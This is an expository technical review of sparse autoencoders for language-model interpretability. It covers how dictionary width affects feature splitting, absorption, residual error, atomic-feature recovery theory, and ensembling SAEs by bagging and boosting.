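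Of the wider SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 (43 percent) were novel. Adding all 657 to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, from 2.72 to about 2.45, which is roughly half the distance to the wider SAE's error of 2.22. The novel latents therefore carry information that the narrower SAE lacks, although adding them also raises L0, the average number of latents that fire on each token.

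Reconstruction latents can't simply be added in the same way. If an SAE already reconstructs a feature at strength 1 and gains a second latent for it, the reconstruction contains the feature at strength 2. Leask and colleagues instead link every pair of latents from the two SAEs whose similarity is above the threshold, then replace the narrow SAE's latents in each linked group with those from the wide SAE. A group may contain one old latent and several new ones that are more specific, as in ordinary splitting. In other groups, a new latent resembles several old ones, which suggests that it combines them.

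Swapping almost always lowers L0. Its effect on the error is less clear, because the main text reports that swaps reduce the error on average, while the appendix reports that they generally increase it. The two results may measure different things. Once all the novel latents have been added, the full sequence of swaps produces the wider SAE, which has a lower error, but a single swap can still increase the error when the rest of the dictionary stays the same. Adding novel latents increases the number of active latents and swapping reduces it, which helps explain why L0 hardly changes between the wider SAEs in the table.

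The 0.7 rule could label latents as novel when they differ only because of random variation between training runs. Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs of the same width, and 94 percent of latents counted as reconstruction latents, leaving 6 percent that would count as novel. The figure was 43 percent between the two narrowest SAEs, so most of the novelty there comes from the extra width. The rule would be less reliable for the TopK SAEs discussed earlier, because many of their latents have no match even in another run of the same width.

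Stitching also worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, at the lower threshold of 0.4. It shows that the narrower SAE in each pair is incomplete, but it can't show that the wider one is complete, because both may lack the same feature.

### Latents that combine several concepts

A wide SAE might merge features that a narrow one represents separately, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes. An L1 penalty also favours merging. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, two separate latents have a total L1 of 2, while a single latent halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an L1 of 1.41. Unlike in absorption, neither feature implies the other.

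An SAE can activate one latent instead of two for a coloured shape if it has a latent for each combination of colour and shape, but this requires a large dictionary. Representing 20 colours and 50 shapes separately takes 70 latents, while representing every combination takes 1,000. Only a wide SAE has room for that many, so extra width can go to combinations of features that the SAE already represented, even while other features still have no latent.

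To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training examples are the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and represented each direction as a sum of four of them on average.

The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The direction for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

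Leask and colleagues also tested whether the breakdowns generally made sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This shows that the meta-latents are related to the latent they make up, but the four wrong answers were random latents, so they were probably easy to rule out.

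The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5 percent of a random direction in 768 dimensions, so the directions in the wide dictionary share a lot of structure. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from that SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Much of what the wide SAE adds is therefore a way to use fewer latents for combinations that a narrower SAE could already express.

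But the remaining 45 percent could include something specific to each latent. An "Einstein" direction could be partly a sum of general concepts and partly a feature of its own. Shared structure also fits Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that the most specific latents are the true features. They expected related features to have similar directions because such features lead the model to make similar predictions. The experiment shows that many latents in wide SAEs can be broken into meaningful parts, but it doesn't show that the language model uses those parts as its basic units.

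### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues found that an SAE's error doesn't fall towards zero as it gets wider. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the result as a power law plus a constant. For an SAE with $m$ latents, this can be written as

$$E(m) = E_\infty + C\,m^{-\gamma}$$

where $E_\infty$ is the error that would remain at unlimited width.

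The errors of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs follow the same pattern. The first doubling of the width reduced the error by 18 percent and the last by 6 percent, whereas under a pure power law every doubling would reduce it by the same percentage. The formula fits all eight errors closely with $E_\infty$ at about 0.96, which is 84 percent of the widest SAE's error. This estimate is rough and comes from one model. The L1 penalty probably accounts for part of the constant because it makes latents fire too weakly, and some of the early improvement may come from the rise in L0.

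Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant might come from parts of the activation that are dense, such as random noise, and so have no sparse description. Engels and colleagues examined the error directly in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted the best linear map from the activation $a$ to the error $a - \hat a$, then split the error into the part the map predicts and the rest.

The split is useful because a missing feature should appear mainly in the linear part. Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature with direction $w$ (a unit vector), and all other features are perpendicular to it. The error is then

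$$a - \hat a = (w \cdot a)\,w$$

which is a linear function of the activation. If a wider SAE adds a latent for the feature, this part of the error disappears.

The linear map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, and less for wider SAEs, as expected if they had found some of the missing features. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear part of the error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as width increased at a fixed L0. In other layers it seemed to fall somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Allowing more latents to fire reduced the nonlinear part.

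Engels and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the nonlinear part contains features that a still wider SAE might find.

- They trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability.
- They kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best active latents. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, almost none of it from the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is not the main cause.
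- They added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how well the language model predicted text. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

The evidence that the nonlinear error persists is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The differences between the two new SAEs are small, and real features overlap, so a missing feature may not produce a perfectly linear error. The claim that the nonlinear error would stay constant in much wider SAEs is also an extrapolation. Still, the total error in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B seems to level off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain too.

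Wider SAEs also have their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues predicted much of the token-to-token variation in a wide SAE's error by multiplying a narrow SAE's error by a constant. Extra latents therefore tend to reduce errors on all tokens without removing the largest ones.

A wider SAE can do worse than a narrower one in some parts of a model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The SAEs they evaluated on the smaller model had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the wider SAEs preserved the model's performance less consistently than the narrower ones at the same L0. On one early layer, the wider SAE also explained unusually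 little variance. He and colleagues suggest that splitting, absorption or training difficulties may be responsible, but they didn't test these explanations.

### How one common concept could use up the latents

The rule that rarer concepts need wider dictionaries assumes that an SAE uses one latent for each common concept and the remaining latents for rarer ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show mathematically how this assumption could fail for concepts that form curves or surfaces.

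They treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature $i$. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on it when present, the SAE has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $N$ is the total number of latents. For a feature that is a single direction with strength 1, the loss is 1 without a latent and about $\lambda$ with one, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. A second latent brings no benefit. The best solution is to give one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, which agrees with the frequency pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet.

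On a circle, by contrast, extra latents can keep lowering the loss. If the radius is 1, the four latents in the earlier example have an average L1 of 1.27. With eight evenly spaced latents, most points lie closer to one of them, and the average L1 can fall to 1.05. With 24, it can fall to 1.01. Michaud and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs trained on a circle spread extra latents around it in this way.

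These reductions in loss can outweigh the benefit of learning a new feature. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, going from four latents to eight lowers the loss by about 0.022 each time the circle is present, or 0.0055 per extra latent. A latent for a new single-direction feature lowers the loss by 0.9 each time that feature is present. Using extra latents to refine the circle therefore lowers the average loss more if the circle is more than about 165 times as common as the new feature. Frequency differences that large are normal in text.

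To see what happens at large widths, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A larger $\alpha$ means that rare features are rarer, and a smaller $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for longer. At the best allocation, one more latent would bring the same benefit wherever it went, so

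$$p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}, \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The number of features $D$ that receive at least one latent then grows as

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta \\[2pt] N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha \end{cases}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, for example, ten times as many latents find only 5.4 times as many features. The share of latents that find a new feature therefore shrinks towards zero as the SAE gets wider. A single curved concept can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

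The loss doesn't show whether this is happening, because it falls as a power law in both cases, as $N^{-\alpha}$ when latents keep finding new features and as $N^{-\beta}$ when most of them go to common manifolds. Templeton and colleagues found that their loss fell roughly as a power law as they used more compute, but this alone doesn't show that the extra latents found new features.

Real SAEs may not behave like this. The paper's best evidence suggests they don't, though the question is still open. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength, the loss kept falling even as SAEs used thousands of latents. Real features vary in strength, and when strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent needs a threshold to fire on only a narrow stretch of a circle, and one threshold can't pick out the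 same stretch for both weak and strong activations.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs that many latents in Gemma Scope SAEs crowd onto one small manifold. Such latents should each have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction, but few latents did. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE the researchers examined closely, all of these neighbours were dead.

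However, Bhalla and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that real SAEs do use some extra latents for curved concepts, though perhaps far below the simulation's 97 percent. The theory also assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features are perpendicular, so it leaves out absorption and overlap between features.

### Choosing a width

Wider dictionaries add information, as stitching shows, but they also use latents for finer or combined versions of what a narrower dictionary already had. So a wider SAE doesn't always represent a particular concept better. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a product review is positive. For each GPT-2 SAE, they picked the single latent that best predicted the answer. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with width, and the pattern differed between datasets.

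They also measured how cleanly they could remove one concept by zeroing up to 50 of its latents. The score is high when a classifier for that concept then fails but classifiers for other concepts still work. Scores tended to fall as the SAEs got wider, though not at every step. One would expect this if a wide SAE divides a concept among many latents, some of which also carry parts of other concepts.

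A rare concept may have a latent only in a wide SAE, while a broad concept may have a cleaner latent in a narrow one, where absorption is also less common. Leask and colleagues found no single width that gives a complete list of features that can't be broken down further, so they recommend trying several widths for each task.

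## Do lost features return when the dictionary grows large enough?

Most tests of wider dictionaries stop at a width where splitting and absorption are still getting worse. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case so far for going wider, arguing that this stage is temporary. They expect a wide enough SAE with a suitable L0 to have separate latents for a parent feature and its children, so a parent that disappears at middle widths should come back at larger ones.

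### A fixed list of atoms

The theory starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. A model has $M$ features, called atoms, and every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ of them:

$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, w_i, \qquad z_i(x) \ge 0$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength. The directions must be far enough apart that an activation determines which atoms are present. Formally, if $W$ is the matrix with the directions as columns, there must be a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

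$$\|Wv\| \ge \gamma \|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

If two different sets of $K$ atoms could produce the same activation, the difference between their coefficient vectors would be a nonzero vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, which the condition rules out.

Peng and colleagues prove that such a description is unique for its size and sparsity, provided that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ atoms with varied strengths. No other dictionary that satisfies the same spacing condition can reproduce every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents per input. If it has fewer than $M$ latents in total, exact reproduction requires at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs. If it has $M$ latents and reproduces every activation exactly using $K$ at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

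Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better over the full range of situations.

The result is conditional and doesn't show that language models have atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that, because SAEs disagree so much, a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

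### What a narrow dictionary should recover

A real SAE probably has far fewer latents than the model has atoms. To cover this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present, and number the atoms from most to least common. The tail mass is the total prevalence of all atoms after the first $m$:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

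An SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs.

The proof compares two errors. A dictionary made of the $m$ most common atoms makes errors only when a rarer atom is present, so its average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$. The theorem assumes that the trained SAE comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, so the SAE's error is at most a constant multiple of $K\,T(m)$. Missing atom $i$ would cause an error at least proportional to $p_i$. If $p_i$ is large enough compared with $T(m)$, an SAE that missed the atom would exceed this bound.

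Suppose that prevalence falls as $1/i^2$. The tail mass is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{i^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad i \le \sqrt{\frac{m}{C}}$$

The guaranteed number of atoms grows as the square root of the width. Going from 512 to 131,072 latents multiplies the width by 256 but the guaranteed atoms by only 16, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary falls by a factor of 16. For a general exponent $\alpha > 1$, the number grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, which is closer to the pattern of word frequencies in ordinary text, the same increase in width multiplies the guaranteed atoms by only 1.7.

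These are growth rates, and the theorem's bound is too loose to give a useful count for a real SAE. Even with $K = 32$, the constants in the proof make $C$ larger than $10^{3000}$, so no atom meets the condition unless the tail mass is practically zero. The proof is still correct, and Peng and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

SAEs trained on simulated activations do far better. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 512-dimensional activations, each the sum of exactly 8 of 4,096 atoms. With an L0 of 8 and a frequency exponent of 1.6, about 94 to 96 percent of the latents at each width had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every wider SAE. These conditions were favourable because the data matched the theory and the SAEs had the correct L0. Earlier synthetic tests, which used a wrong L0 or more crowded features, often failed.

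The recovery principle also requires any two atoms to appear separately some of the time, so it doesn't apply to hierarchies. Another theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. An SAE recovers the firing patterns of all three if the parent's prevalence exceeds a constant times the tail mass beyond the $m/3$ most common families.

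This version doesn't guarantee the directions, because there is more than one correct choice. For a parent $p$, a child $c$ and any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_p w_p + z_c w_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,w_p + z_c\,(w_c - \lambda w_p)$$

The right-hand side subtracts part of the parent's direction from the child's and makes up for it by firing the parent's latent more strongly. Both latents still fire on the same inputs as before. Absorption instead weakens the parent's latent when the child is present, and can reduce it to zero.

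### Testing persistence

If the theory is right, many latents of a narrow SAE should reappear in every wider one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the width each time. They also raised L0 from 32 in the four narrowest SAEs to 64 in the next three and 128 in the two widest.

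A latent counted as persistent if its decoder direction had a one-to-one match in every wider SAE, at the usual threshold of 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 percent were persistent for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron. Comparing firing patterns instead of directions gave 60 and 66 percent.

Control runs on Gemini help to interpret these figures:

| Width | Original L0 | Matched in another run of the same width | Persistent, original L0 | Persistent, L0 of 128 |
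|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 59% | 43% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 73% | 59% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

At 32,768 latents, persistence is almost as high as agreement between two runs that differ only in their seed, so much of the shortfall from 100 percent may come from randomness in training rather than the change in width. The test is also easier at this width, because a latent needs matches in only two wider SAEs, while a latent in the narrowest SAE needs matches in eight.

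Common latents persist more often, as the recovery principle implies. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time, though the link was weaker in the narrowest SAEs. The link isn't specific to the atomic theory, because common latents also tend to agree better between seeds.

A latent's direction can persist even when the latent loses much of its coverage. If a parent and child are perpendicular, a latent halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent, just enough to count as a match. The lower shares for firing patterns therefore better measure whether a concept keeps its full coverage.

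Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on different text. They split their datasets by whether they used Wikipedia, made a second split at random, and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on each part and on the full collection. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched across pairs of SAEs. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which data varies most, at most 15 percent matched, and usually about 1 percent. The full collection contains all the other parts, so some pairs shared training data, but PCA used the same data and still produced far fewer matches. However, PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its axes can rotate a long way when several of them account for similar amounts of variation.

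*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, included a further prediction that SAEs trained on different embedding models share features. In the later paper, only about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the widest Gemini SAE (8 percent) had a Nemotron counterpart whose firing pattern correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. Some of the shared latents fired on strikingly specific subjects, such as trade tariffs and mechanical bearings.

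### Parents and children

The most distinctive prediction is that a wide SAE has latents for both a parent and its children. Peng and colleagues used three collections with known hierarchies:

- the 200,000 most frequent English words, grouped by their first letter and first two letters
- 69,182 cities, grouped by country and continent
- 123,495 species, grouped by six ranks from kingdom to genus

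For each category, the researchers chose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 on half the data, then measured F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so they embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of just the name.

They also searched for hierarchies without using labels and found 114,762 parent-child pairs in the widest Gemini SAE, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A pair could qualify if the parent's latent fired on somewhat more than 70 percent of the texts that activated the child's latent. The parent's latent could therefore miss over a quarter of those texts, so the number of pairs doesn't show that absorption is rare.

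The letter "a" gives the clearest example of a parent that disappears and returns. The table shows the share of words that activated the best Gemini latent for "a", by their first two letters:

| Width | L0 | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the "a" latent missed most of those words. At 131,072, it still had latents for the two-letter beginnings, but its "a" latent fired on nearly all the words. F1 for "a" therefore falls and then rises as the SAEs get wider, and Peng and colleagues found the same pattern for some other letters. They call the dip mesoscale feature splitting, because the splitting happens only at middle widths.

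Comparing directions would have missed the "a" latent's loss of coverage. In both the 512-latent and 2,048-latent SAEs, the latent pointed mostly along the "a" direction of the widest SAE, with coefficients of 0.91 and 0.92.

### How a parent could return

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by comparing latents in narrow SAEs to molecules, which combine several atoms. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "pet", "cat" and "dog". A text about a cat contains "pet" and "cat" at strength 1, and a text about a dog contains "pet" and "dog". The result depends on how many latents the SAE can devote to the family:

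| Latents | Directions learned | Active for a cat | Active for a dog | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | the shared latent | the shared latent | 0.5 |
| Two | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | "pet + cat" | "pet + dog" | 0 |
| Three | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | "pet" and "cat" | "pet" and "dog" | 0 |

With one latent, the direction is a mixture, but the latent fires on every pet. With two latents, neither fires on both animals, although each direction still contains "pet". With three latents, the SAE can represent each atom separately.

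In this simple form of the example, the third latent adds nothing, because two latents already give zero error with only one active per text. The third becomes useful when the strengths vary independently, as the hierarchical theorem assumes. If "pet" has strength 1 and "cat" has strength 0.5, the "pet + cat" latent reconstructs both at strength 0.75, for a squared error of 0.125. Separate latents remove this error, but only if the SAE can activate two at once. A low L0 can therefore keep the parent from returning even when the dictionary has room for it.

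Molecules could also explain latents that respond to several loosely related things. One latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on a question about the robots in the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction by combining 17 directions from the widest SAE, which captured 95 percent of its squared length. The same procedure would capture only about 14 percent for a random direction in that space, so having 131,072 candidates to choose from doesn't explain the match.

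However, this calculation treats the widest SAE's latents as the atoms. Leask and colleagues did the reverse and broke a wide SAE's latents into more general parts. In both cases a direction can be written as a sum of others, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show which directions the model uses. Some of the widest SAE's latents may also be molecules. Peng and colleagues didn't train a second 131,072-latent SAE on the same model with a new seed, so nobody knows how many of these supposed atoms would reappear in another run.

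### Width or L0?

The SAE that lost the "a" latent had an L0 of 32, and the one that recovered it had an L0 of 128. To separate the effect of L0 from that of width, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents at an L0 of 128, and the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This weakens the claim that extra width restored the parent latent, since a higher L0 seems to have prevented the loss. However, they did not test a width of 2,048, where the "a" latent had missed most words, so they could have missed a narrow dip.

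The same problem affects another sign that atoms separate. The median cosine similarity between latents for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072. But L0 also doubled between those two SAEs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already shown that too low an L0 makes directions overlap, so the higher L0 could also explain the drop.

Raising L0 everywhere doesn't fully solve the problem. In the Gemini control runs, an L0 of 128 reduced persistence at all three widths. For Nemotron, persistence fell at the two smaller widths but rose slightly at 32,768. The best L0 probably increases with width, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on artificial data, but the theorem uses the same $K$ at every width. It also assumes that every input contains exactly $K$ atoms, whereas in real text a long passage presumably involves more concepts than a single word.

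A calculation by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also makes sparsity the deciding factor. They consider $n$ related concepts present at once, each with a shared part of length 1 and a distinct part of length $s$. If each active latent adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the loss, one latent for the shared part costs less than $n$ separate latents when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{s^2 n}{n-1}$$

Width doesn't appear in the formula. For example, if two concepts have distinct parts of length 0.5, the shared latent has the lower loss once the penalty reaches 0.5, even if the dictionary has room for both concepts. Here the SAE loses the children instead of the parent, but extra latents again can't make up for too strong a penalty.

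### A theory with the opposite conclusion

Dictionary learning, the general method that SAEs approximate, gives a very different result with an L1 penalty. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a parent latent and a child latent that fires only when the parent does, unless the two have the same direction. Splitting avoids this combination by replacing the parent with latents for its children, and absorption avoids it by making the parent fire only when none of those children is present.

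The parent also does not return at large widths. As in the earlier example of "blue" and "square", one combined latent has a lower L1 penalty than two separate ones. Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, there is an optimal solution with at most one active latent for each activation. Splitting can then continue until every distinct direction in the data, measured from the decoder bias, has its own latent.

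Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no pair that violated it among 3,700 frequently active latents. This is consistent with the hierarchies in the Gemini SAE, because a child's latent there could fire on some texts without its parent's, and a single such exception can be enough to satisfy the condition.

The two theories can both be correct because they assume different losses. An L1 penalty always rewards an SAE for merging latents that fire together. Peng and colleagues only cap the number of active latents at $K$, so merging has no advantage when the SAE already has enough active latents for everything in the input. Their spacing condition also excludes any dictionary that contains "pet", "cat" and "pet + cat" together, since the third direction is a sum of the other two. Ordinary SAE training allows such dictionaries. A TopK SAE is therefore closer to the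 favourable case than an SAE with an L1 penalty, but the theorem doesn't cover every dictionary it could learn.

Curved concepts are a further difficulty because the recovery principle assumes that every atom is a single direction. Michaud and colleagues showed that common curves or surfaces could take up most of a wide dictionary. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce curves when they fire in overlapping patterns. They recorded how strongly 12 month-related latents fired on all 366 dates and recovered the curved arrangement of the calendar from those numbers alone. This shows that a few latents can preserve the shape, but not that months are atoms, because latents that each cover one stretch of a continuous loop would produce a similar arrangement.

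### Weighing the evidence on width

Wider SAEs still do worse on most direct measurements. Absorption rose with width in all seven designs that SAEBench compared, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell with width in seven SAE variants as well as in Gemma Scope. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE isn't enough to solve absorption.

Peng and colleagues can answer that these SAEs had too low an L0, or were at the middle widths where parents disappear. The earlier spelling tests partly support this reply, since a higher L0 nearly eliminated absorption in a wide TopK SAE. But the higher L0 also made the letter latents less precise, and a parent feature has not truly returned if many of the extra words its latent fires on don't belong to the concept.

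The evidence for recovery also comes from an embedding model, whose atoms may not resemble those of a model that generates text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

Training could be another obstacle, because the theorem assumes a loss close to the best possible, and nobody knows the best possible loss for a real model. The widest Gemini SAE needed twice as many training steps as the others and a stronger correction for dead latents, and larger dictionaries may be even harder to train well.

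Even perfect persistence wouldn't show how many features are missing, because the calculation includes only features that at least one SAE learned. The recovery principle implies that the missing features are the rare ones, some of which may matter for safety.

Varying width and L0 separately could decide between the two accounts. Researchers would train TopK SAEs on the residual stream of a model such as Gemma 2 2B, with widths from a few thousand to more than a million latents, several values of L0 at each width, and several seeds for each combination. They would then measure the precision and recall of the first-letter latents and check for more specific latents alongside them. The atomic theory predicts that, at a suitable L0, the widest SAEs have parent latents with high precision and recall, as well as separate latents for the children. If splitting continues without limit, recall should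 keep falling with width at every L0 that leaves the parent latents precise. Repeating the experiment with an L1 penalty would show whether the outcome depends on the loss, as the two theories together imply.

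## How are several autoencoders combined into one decomposition?

Researchers can train several SAEs and combine their outputs instead of widening one dictionary. Gadgil and colleagues adapted two standard methods for this from supervised learning, where combining models often improves predictions. In naive bagging, the SAEs differ only in their random seed, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones, and the ensemble sums their reconstructions.

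### Adding outputs joins the dictionaries

Suppose there are $J$ SAEs. On a given activation, SAE $j$ has latents $c^{(j)}$, decoder directions $W^{(j)}$ and decoder bias $b^{(j)}$. The ensemble gives each SAE a weight $\alpha_j$ and returns

$$\hat a = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j \left(W^{(j)} c^{(j)} + b^{(j)}\right) = \begin{bmatrix} W^{(1)} & \cdots & W^{(J)} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1 c^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ \alpha_J c^{(J)} \end{bmatrix} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j b^{(j)}$$

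The right-hand side has the form of a single SAE's decoder. Its dictionary contains every direction from every member, and each latent's strength is multiplied by its SAE's weight. Researchers can therefore examine an ensemble's latents in the same way as those of one SAE. The formula does not remove duplicates, so a direction that every member learns appears $J$ times.

The result covers only the decoder. In naive bagging, all the encoders take the same activation as input, so they can be stacked too, and an ensemble of ReLU SAEs is exactly one wide ReLU SAE. An ensemble of TopK SAEs differs slightly from one wide TopK SAE because it keeps the $k$ largest latents of each member instead of the $Jk$ largest overall. In boosting, the later encoders get errors that depend on the earlier SAEs, and a single encoder layer generally can't reproduce this dependence.

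Combining SAEs also increases the number of active latents. For Pythia-160M, Gadgil and colleagues combined eight TopK SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, of which 128 can be active at once. The ensemble can therefore have 1,024 active latents on one token, more than the activation's 768 dimensions. With that many directions available, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions are features.

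### How the two methods train and run

Ordinary bagging trains each model on a random resample of the data. Gadgil and colleagues call their version naive because it skips this step. Every SAE gets the same data, which isolates the effect of the starting weights and avoids storing resampled copies of very large datasets. If $g_j(a)$ is the output of SAE $j$, the ensemble returns

$$\hat a_{\text{bag}} = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(a)$$

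No SAE needs the output of another, so all of them can train and run at the same time.

Boosting works in a fixed order. Let $r_1 = a$ be the activation and $r_j$ the error that remains after the first $j-1$ SAEs. Then

$$r_{j+1} = r_j - g_j(r_j), \qquad \hat a_{\text{boost}} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(r_j)$$

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the first SAE on the activations in the usual way, then freeze it.
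2. Pass each activation through the frozen SAEs in order, subtracting each output before moving to the next.
3. Train a new SAE to reconstruct what is left, with the same loss and the same sparsity setting.
4. Freeze the new SAE and repeat from step 2.

The finished boosting ensemble runs its SAEs in the order they were trained, because each encoder takes as input the error left by the SAEs before it. On one GPU, a single SAE for Gemma 2 2B took about 11 hours to train, naive bagging with eight SAEs took 89 hours, and boosting took 125. With eight GPUs, naive bagging would take about 11 hours, but the boosting rounds would still have to run one after another.

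### Two SAEs on the same input

Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors giving the directions of two features, and let the activation be $4u + 3v$. Suppose one SAE has a latent for $u$ only, while another SAE, trained with a different seed, has latents for both.

Naive bagging halves every strength. The combined dictionary has two copies of the feature $u$, each at strength 2, which add up to the correct 4. It has only one copy of the feature $v$, at strength 1.5, so the reconstruction is missing half of $v$.

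In boosting, the first SAE returns $4u$ and the second receives only the remaining $3v$. If the second SAE has learned $v$, it returns $3v$, and the two outputs add up to the original input, $4u + 3v$.

| | First SAE adds | Second SAE adds | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive bagging | $2u$ | $2u + 1.5v$ | $4u + 1.5v$ | 2.25 |
| Boosting | $4u$ | $3v$ | $4u + 3v$ | 0 |

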